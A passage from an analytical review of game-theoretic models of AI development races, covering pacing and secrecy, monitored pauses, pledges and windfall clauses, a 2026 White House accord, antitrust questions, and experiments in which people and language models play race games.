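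The model also includes only two firms. A third firm that refused to keep to the slower pace would push the frontier above the threshold by itself. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies shift towards speed when the same resources are divided among more of them.

The model assumes that safety progresses on its own and that firms can't fund faster progress. Speed is therefore the only thing they give up for safety, and the model doesn't address who should fund the research. If safety researchers learn mainly by studying the most capable systems, slowing those systems might also slow the threshold's advance. The model also assumes that everyone knows exactly where the threshold is, whereas real developers disagree about whether they have already passed it.

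Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. Development costs nothing in the model, so a firm that slows down saves no money. The firms also care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they took any of the losses to society into account.

### When progress is secret

AI companies usually have internal systems more advanced than the ones they sell. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a system and deploying it. A new system earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after the lag.

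A firm that secretly stops pacing can now race for L units of time before its rival notices. It builds a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can't close by racing in response. Once both firms are racing, the cheating firm's profit at every moment is exp(β(1 − g)L) times what it would be in an even race. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting, so the threat of a race deters it only up to some maximum lag, L*.

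Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant and the other numbers are those of the example. Fudenberg and Koh's condition then gives these limits:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which both firms pace |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so a lag is meaningful only relative to how long a race would last on average before it ended in disaster. At a hazard of 0.9, a race would last 1.1 units, and the firms can tolerate a lag of a little over half that. At 0.6, it would last 1.7 units, and they can tolerate a lag of only a twentieth of that. At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm paces regardless of what its rival may be hiding. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so short lags make pacing possible but don't guarantee it.

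Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by giving access to an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. This would shorten the lag before rivals learn of a firm's progress, without requiring the firm to release anything. The case for doing so is probably stronger than their model suggests, because the model assumes a system is harmless until its developer deploys it. A company's own staff may use a system before then, and METR published an assessment of the risks from such internal use in May 2026.

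### Can news travel too fast?

In some models, faster detection is not an advantage. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop advancing the frontier but can never restart. The danger comes from these advances, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. Each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay.

In one example, a firm's payoff is 10 times its current profit if both firms stop, about 1.18 times if both race for ever, and 0.74 times if it stops alone and its rival never notices. If news of a stop takes too long to reach the rival, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing for ever is an equilibrium. But the delay has to average more than 15 units of time, when a race would last only one unit before disaster. Stopping together is worth so much more than racing that even a small chance of the rival responding in time justifies stopping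 first.

The firms find it harder to stop racing if each fears that the other is irrational and will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that the outcome depends on how much each firm trusts the other to be rational. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever in any equilibrium.

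Faster news can make it either easier or harder for the firms to stop racing. Suppose each sees about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, both can stop at the start. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they can't, because each would rather keep racing until it hears that the other has stopped. Below 0.6 units, a firm can risk stopping first because its rival would respond quickly enough.

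This problem depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh defend it by arguing that a firm would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure to restart. That may be true of a company that leaves the industry, but one that keeps its staff and chips busy with safety research or serving customers could restart quickly. The model with adjustable speeds fits that kind of pause better, and in that model a shorter lag never makes pacing harder.

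### A pause that becomes harder to police

Monitoring costs money, and the amount needed may grow. Gan models this with two countries, a leader and a follower, that agree to stop capability research for 36 months. They face a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 3.2 if it advances alone and its rival doesn't respond, 2.5 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. If monitoring exposes a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its research and both get 1.

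Neither country gains by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 percent, because the expected payoff from cheating is then at most 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is the payoff from mutual restraint. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month, and a country has w months to respond, the chance of timely discovery is 1 − e^(−mw), so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Monitoring is worth at most 1.5 to each country, the difference between the payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual racing.

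The window shrinks even if both countries comply, because their stock of computing power keeps growing. A follower that starts to cheat late in the pause has more chips to do it with and reaches the leader's level sooner:

| Month of the pause | Time for a cheating follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
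| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 in month 18.9, and the agreement is no longer viable. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement viable through month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unviable from the start. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would reach its limit in month 10.9. Verified safety research by both countries would extend the limit to month 25.5, by making restraint safer and therefore more valuable. For comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

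These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and mutual racing is an equilibrium throughout. The general point depends less on those payoffs: inspectors could correctly report that the capability gap had not changed while the time left to respond to a breach was running out.

The threat to restart must also be credible. It is credible with the payoffs above, because racing is worth 1 and waiting only 0.6, but those payoffs assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. Gan fits the rest of the model to a scenario in which that chance is 80 percent at the start of the pause. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original price of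 monitoring, the agreement can then sustain itself only until month 10.4.

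## Do pledges, penalties and shared prizes make safety spending stable?

Threatening to race if a rival breaks an agreement is risky, because carrying out the threat would endanger both developers. Developers could instead slow down a careless rival, help a careful one, sign a pledge that carries penalties, or promise in advance to give away part of the prize.

### Punishing and rewarding rivals

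A developer can slow a rival by reporting its misconduct to regulators or the press, or by refusing to work with it. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds this kind of punishment to the short race described earlier. A careful developer moves at speed 1, a careless one at a higher speed s, and a careless winner loses everything with probability p.

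Punishers in this model are always careful. Once a punisher has seen its rival skip precautions, it reduces the rival's speed for the rest of the race, and it loses some speed itself because punishing takes effort. If both lose the same amount, x, imitation favours punishers over careless developers when p is above about

1 − 1/(3s − 2x).

With s = 1.5, the threshold is 78 percent without punishment, 60 percent when x = 1, and 33 percent when x = 1.5, a punishment that stops the careless developer completely.

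Punishment that sets the punisher back as much as its rival doesn't change who wins unless it stops the rival completely. A careless developer that is only slowed still finishes first. The delay matters in the model because it lowers the developer's winnings per round. If developers care about their total winnings instead, slowing the rival achieves nothing.

Punishment changes the winner only if it slows the rival more than it slows the punisher, by a margin larger than the careless developer's speed advantage of 0.5. If the punisher loses 0.3 and the rival loses 1, their speeds fall to 0.7 and 0.5, so the careful developer wins. Imitation then favours punishers even when carelessness carries no risk.

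Han and colleagues consider this a drawback because it suppresses risk-taking that earns developers more per round when p is below 33 percent. It is a drawback only if winnings per round are the right measure and only the developers' interests count.

Punishment also tends to die out. When all developers are careful, those who would never punish do as well as those who would, so they can gradually replace the punishers. Careless developers can then return.

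Rewards work differently. A rewarder is always careful and gives careful rivals extra speed, for example by sharing knowledge or lending staff. If it gives g and loses x, imitation favours rewarders over careless developers when

p > 1 − (1 + g − x)/(3s).

If a rewarder gives up 0.5 units of its own speed to add 1 unit to another developer's, the threshold falls from 78 to 67 percent. A reward helps only if it adds more speed than the giver loses, whereas punishment can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the rival. Rewarders stay rare because a careful developer that accepts help and gives none always does better than they do. They still reduce carelessness, because they can displace careless developers before the careful developers that give no help displace the rewarders.

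Rewards don't suppress risk-taking when the risk of disaster is low. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medicines. Under the knowledge-sharing pact between a leader and a laggard, the leader keeps sharing because stopping would restart the race.

### Penalties only for those who sign

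*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two developers first choose whether to sign a pledge to be careful. The pledge takes effect only if both sign, and a signatory that then skips precautions is punished with a loss of speed. A developer that refuses to sign can be careless without penalty, but so can its rival.

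Suppose first that signatories keep their word. With s = 1.5 and the same prize as before, a developer's average payoff per round is:

| | Rival signs | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer signs | 50 | 75(1 − p) |
| Developer stays out | 75(1 − p) | 75(1 − p) |

If p is above 33 percent, signing is better when the rival signs and no worse when it doesn't, so a developer can sign without trusting its rival to do the same. Below 33 percent, developers stay out and are better off by the model's measure. The option to stay out makes each developer's choice match their joint interest. This option also protects careful developers, because they learn before the race starts whether a rival intends to be careless.

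The pledge still needs a penalty that deters cheats. If punishing a cheat slows each side by 1 unit, imitation favours honest signatories over cheats only when the risk p is above 60 percent. If the punisher loses 0.3 units of speed and the cheat loses 1, imitation favours honest signatories at any level of risk. An outside institution can punish instead, so that only the cheat loses speed. It needs to remove just over 0.5 units for the cheat to lose the race. Using an institution also solves the problem of signatories who leave the punishing to others.

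Han and colleagues use simulations to compare pledges to a policy of punishing every careless developer. When punishment is strong and burdens the punisher little, this policy suppresses careless development even at low risk, whereas pledges do not. When punishment burdens the punisher heavily, carelessness remains common at intermediate risk, and pledges make it rarer. Pledges therefore work better when a regulator can't tell how large the risk is.

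Regulating everyone is probably better than relying on pledges when the risk is known to be high or falls on the public, because a pledge doesn't bind a careless developer who hasn't joined it. The pledge also covers only two developers, and if one refuses, the other is not bound either. Han and colleagues leave pledges among larger groups for future work. If the same rule applied to six companies, one refusal could release the other five.

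### Promising to share the prize

In a windfall clause, developers promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits they make from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. Bova and colleagues add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a developer values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let v be the value that developers place on seeing the whole prize go to good causes. If the winner avoids a disaster, the payoffs are:

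- winner: (1 − τ) + τv
- loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τv

Both developers get the same benefit from the donation, so the difference between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. Each then has less reason to cut precautions in order to win.

For example, two developers with public capabilities, µ = 2 and e = 0.5 face a 23 percent risk of disaster without a clause. If the winner gives away half the prize and v = 0.75, winning is worth 0.875 and losing is worth 0.625. The effective enmity, which is the gap between these values divided by the value of winning, falls from 0.5 to 0.29, and the risk falls to 14 percent. If the winner gives away the whole prize, neither developer gains by winning, so both choose complete safety.

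Whether a developer would sign depends on how much it values the donations. If the winner gives away everything, each developer can expect v, so it should sign if v is above what it can expect without a clause, which is 0.58 in this example. With e = 1, this threshold falls to 0.29 for two developers and 0.07 for five, because the race is so dangerous that they can expect little without a clause. With e = 0.1 and two developers, it rises to 0.90. Developers are therefore most willing to sign when the clause would prevent the most danger.

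A developer might still prefer to let its rivals sign while keeping its own winnings. Bova and colleagues avoid this by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. A developer that refuses then faces the original race instead of one against rivals who have given up part of their prize.

Developers can also sign after they learn who is ahead. With e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.25 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.5. If v = 0.6, a promise to give away 62.5 percent of the prize would let the leader choose complete safety and raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75.

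But a leader that is at least 0.5 ahead is already completely safe, so the clause only costs it money. Leads this large occur in 56 percent of races in the example with two developers, so Bova and colleagues seem too optimistic in concluding that developers would rarely want to withdraw once they knew each other's capabilities. In the model, these withdrawals would not increase the risk of disaster, but the good causes would receive nothing.

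A winner might also refuse to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with transformative AI could be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If its rivals expect this, the clause won't make them more careful. The idea is harder to apply to states, since a state can't easily give away a share of its military dominance.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for slower AI development. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the call.

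On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain.) As Gan describes the one-page text, each company commits to four layers of controls:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
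- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that reviews the findings.

The signatories also agreed to hold regular meetings on safety standards. The text says the four layers might later become law, but it contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

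David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, defended the accord by saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that trust and innovation don't conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Customers' trust could offset some of the cost of safety, but the gain would be small compared with an enormous prize for coming first. Amodei, who also signed, called the accord only "a start".

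In the pledge model, a pledge without penalties is no help against cheats, because imitation favours honest signatories only when the risk is above 78 percent, the same threshold as with no pledge. Outside audits could supply the evidence needed for penalties, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so rivals might never learn of a breach.

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race even if every company complies. It leaves each company free to choose its own speed, and each still gains as much as before from arriving early. The audits could lead companies to do more safety research, so Gan calculates what would happen if every company had to devote a larger share of its computing power to it:

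| Computing power for safety | Computing power for capability research in a race | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Giving safety research five times as much computing power reduces the risk by less than a third, partly because the companies respond by racing faster. The extra research makes each stage of development less dangerous, so the companies have less to gain by slowing down.

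The size of this response depends on the model's unrealistic assumption that companies get no value from serving customers. In the bottom row, they therefore put 75 percent of their computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. A company that had to keep its original 45 percent for customers would have at most 30 percent left for capability research. The safety requirement would then slow the race, and the risk would probably fall well below 53.6 percent. This doesn't affect Gan's argument about the accord, because the accord doesn't require any particular share for safety.

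Gan's formulas also give a rough size for the penalty. If three companies agreed to the pace of the common rule, one that secretly arrived a month early would raise its expected payoff by about 2.7 percent, after allowing for its own share of the added danger. The penalty would have to cost it at least that much for each month gained. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and 2.7 percent of $2 trillion is about $54 billion.

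Sharing the prize could achieve more than the safety requirement in the table. One of Gan's variants is equivalent to cutting the prize to a third of its size, as if the winner gave away the rest. Racing companies then put 8 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. By the model's formulas, each company's expected payoff rises by about a third, even if it places no value on the donation, because its chance of avoiding a catastrophe doubles while its expected payoff without one falls by only a third. As in Bova and colleagues' model, this works only if the companies believe the winner will pay.

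### May companies agree to slow down?

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or restrict output, and a joint decision to delay better products could look like a restriction on output. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, September 2026).

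The lawsuit matters for the models because many of them rely on communication. Public statements are one way to build the trust needed for restraint in an assurance game. If such statements can serve as evidence of a conspiracy, companies have a reason to keep quiet even when all of them would prefer to slow down. Antitrust law may also rule out some penalties. A single company can usually refuse to work with a careless rival, but a joint refusal by several competitors may be an illegal boycott. Courts are also unlikely to enforce an illegal pledge.

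AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Judging by the October headline, the Trump administration sees the request as an attempt by large companies to protect themselves from competition. Chen raises a similar concern about safety rules, because the largest developers can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. Twenty-six state attorneys general urged Congress to pass AI safety and transparency laws without shielding the leading companies from competition.

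Agreements on safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law than agreements on speed. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which authorities weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition, rather than treating them as automatically illegal. The accord's regular meetings might qualify, though they could still raise antitrust concerns. A common limit on research is harder to classify. It would free computing power for existing customers but delay better systems, and Gan's model can't show whether customers would gain or lose overall.

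A law limiting speed would avoid much of this problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need to agree among themselves. The accord mentions future laws, but they would codify its four layers of controls and still let each company choose its own speed.

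## What do people and language models do when they play these games?

A few researchers have tested these ideas by having people or language models play the developers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, describes the closest test, an online experiment that builds on the short race of Han and colleagues.

### A race for £2

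The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant ran a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever went further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

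Players also earned a little in each round. Each earned 1 unit if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the safe rival earned 0.6. A single round is therefore a deadlock. The danger came only at the end, when a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk p, which was set at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups.

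Over nine rounds, two players who are always safe can each expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59. Two who are always unsafe can each expect (50 + 9 × 2)(1 − p) = 68(1 − p). Mutual safety is worth more once p is above about 13 percent. If players had to make one choice for the whole race, the three groups would have been playing these games:

| Maximum risk (p) | Unsafe alone (T) | Both safe (R) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe alone (S) | Game |
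|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

Under the general formula for an assurance game, a player should choose safety at 60 percent only if they think the rival is at least 68 percent likely to do the same. At 90 percent, a likelihood of 3 percent is enough.

However, players could switch between safe and unsafe moves in every round, which makes a single unsafe move tempting. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move wins the race by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, one unsafe move in nine rounds carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium. Fernández Domingos and Han compared it with three other simple strategies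 and found that, at a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. At 10 and 60 percent, players in equilibrium start unsafe and stay unsafe.

### People barely responded to the risk

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected less unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but from the second round on, participants played unsafely 56 percent of the time in both groups. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk to affect how they played. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafely in the race (coefficient −0.045, p = 0.15).

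The experiment could have missed a small effect of risk, but not one as large as evolutionary game theory predicts. The theory predicts that when players reliably imitate whoever earns more, unsafe play falls from 98 percent at the middle risk level to 2 percent at the highest. To fit the human data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation so noisy that a player has only a 52 percent chance of copying someone who earns 10 units more. That is close to chance, so the fit gives the theory little support.

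The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that early participants weren't behaving as predicted. Unsafe play was more common in this group, at 64 percent, and simple comparisons with the other two groups gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.02. But they recruited this group later, and 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of participants in the 60 percent group. The difference is no longer statistically significant in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and risk preference and accounts for paired players influencing each other.

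### The rival's last move and falling behind

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round on. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had. In the fullest regression, for a player who was safe in the previous round, a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That would raise a 50 percent chance of being unsafe to 65 percent.

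The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had been safe in the previous round, players were less likely to be unsafe the further ahead they were (coefficient −0.296 per step, p = 0.048). Being a step further behind would raise a 50 percent chance of being unsafe to 57 percent. Without a control for the player's first move, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and the p-value rises to 0.11. After their own unsafe move, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

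Falling behind is also hard to interpret in this game. A player can be a step behind only if the rival has made two more unsafe moves than the player, so apparent fear of losing may be retaliation for unsafe moves the rival made several rounds earlier.

Exploratory findings like these are better treated as hypotheses for another experiment. Researchers who examine many relationships after seeing the data will find some with low p-values by chance, and 0.048 is easy to reach that way. The result for the rival's last move is more believable, partly because people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas also often copy each other. But the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout. These regressions also don't establish cause and effect, because each move depends on everything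 both players did before.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano and three of Google's Gemini Flash models. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself, which produced 60 records of play per model.

In the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was close to that at 54 percent. GPT-5-nano (17 percent), Sonnet 5 (22 percent) and Opus 5 (33 percent) were safer, while the Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The models also responded to risk in different ways. The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices at each maximum risk, for the models with published figures:

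| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99 | 98 | 2 |

Opus 5's choices changed the most with the level of risk. It chose the unsafe option nearly every time at the lowest risk and almost never at high risk, which is close to what would earn two players the most together. This may be easier for a model playing a copy of itself than for rival developers, since both copies tend to reason the same way.

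People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues grouped records with similar sequences of moves and found 11 common patterns. People used all 11, whereas all of Opus 5's races and 93 percent of Sonnet 5's fell into the same two patterns. A model whose average is close to the human one can therefore still behave very differently from people. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Sonnet 5 did next. The best predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

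Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, but only with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model became steadily more or less unsafe as rivals were added. The comparison is rough because extra companies also changed the payoffs in each round and made the prompt longer.

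A model's choices depended heavily on how the prompt described its company's executive. Changing the executive from the most cautious type to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. How well the models understood the race is also unclear. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and much smaller model, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Stronger models would probably do far better, but nobody has published the same test for the seven models above.

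### Stories change how models play

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested 15 models on a wider range of situations, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts. Each was a short story about a dangerous choice, such as whether a defence minister should accept limits on autonomous weapons. On average, both copies of a model cooperated in 47 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57 percent of the stag hunts. The averages conceal enormous differences:

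| | Prisoner's dilemmas | Stag hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemmas than in the stag hunts, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the stag hunts. One possible reason is that not cooperating in a stag hunt is the cautious choice, since it protects a player whose partner doesn't cooperate.

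When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and showed models only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, much of the cooperation disappeared, and the models defected about 91 percent of the time. The same model can therefore look cooperative or selfish depending on how a researcher words the game, so it is risky to infer from a payoff table how an AI adviser would behave in a real race.

### War games

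War games make players' decisions more realistic, but researchers can't control the payoffs. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies. They negotiate, choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can act in secret. If a team develops a radically transformative AI system, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) summarises what three facilitators learned from running 43 of these games between 2020 and 2024.

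Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Companies close to the finish tended to ignore safety until the very end or tried to persuade governments to help pay for it. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, which resembles the sabotage in Root's model more than the stable deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. The best outcomes came when players built trust early and agreed on strict verification.

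In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues give impressions rather than counts for most of these patterns, and facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators had also designed the game, judged the players' moves and helped write the paper. The rules gave each team its own conditions for victory, which may have caused some of the racing.

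RAND ran a different exercise six times, with participants advising the US president. They learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China, though the exercise did not test whether China would accept. This fits the models in which perceived risk determines whether a state holds back, although participants' existing views of China may have shaped both their fears and their advice.

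### From participants to firms and states

Fernández Domingos and Han's participants could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2, and had two minutes for each decision. People may gamble more freely with a few pounds than a board would with a company. A board also has lawyers, investors and weeks to think, and a government has rival ministries. These could make an organisation more sensitive than the participants were to the difference between a 60 and a 90 percent risk, or they could spread responsibility so widely that nobody acts on the risk. We can't tell which from this experiment.

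The kind of risk matters more. A setback in the experiment hurt only a player who had won or tied, so someone who stayed half a step behind was safe. In the models of shared risk, losing the race does not protect a developer. Extending the setback to the loser would change little, as in Han and colleagues' short race, because a safe loser has only about 5 units left. A catastrophe would destroy things that a developer had before the race began, and the participants had nothing comparable at stake.

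They also couldn't talk to each other, sign a pledge or punish a rival except by being unsafe themselves. But they saw every move their rival made, which makes tit-for-tat easy. Real developers don't see every move. If laboratories can hide unsafe development for months, their rivals may react to rumours instead, and a false rumour could set off the same response as a real breach.

The war games allow talk, secrecy and teams, but their players have nothing at stake outside the game. Experiments with language models don't make up for this, because a model's choices can change with one sentence in the prompt. They are better evidence of what might happen if firms or governments let such models make these decisions, though only for the model and instructions tested.
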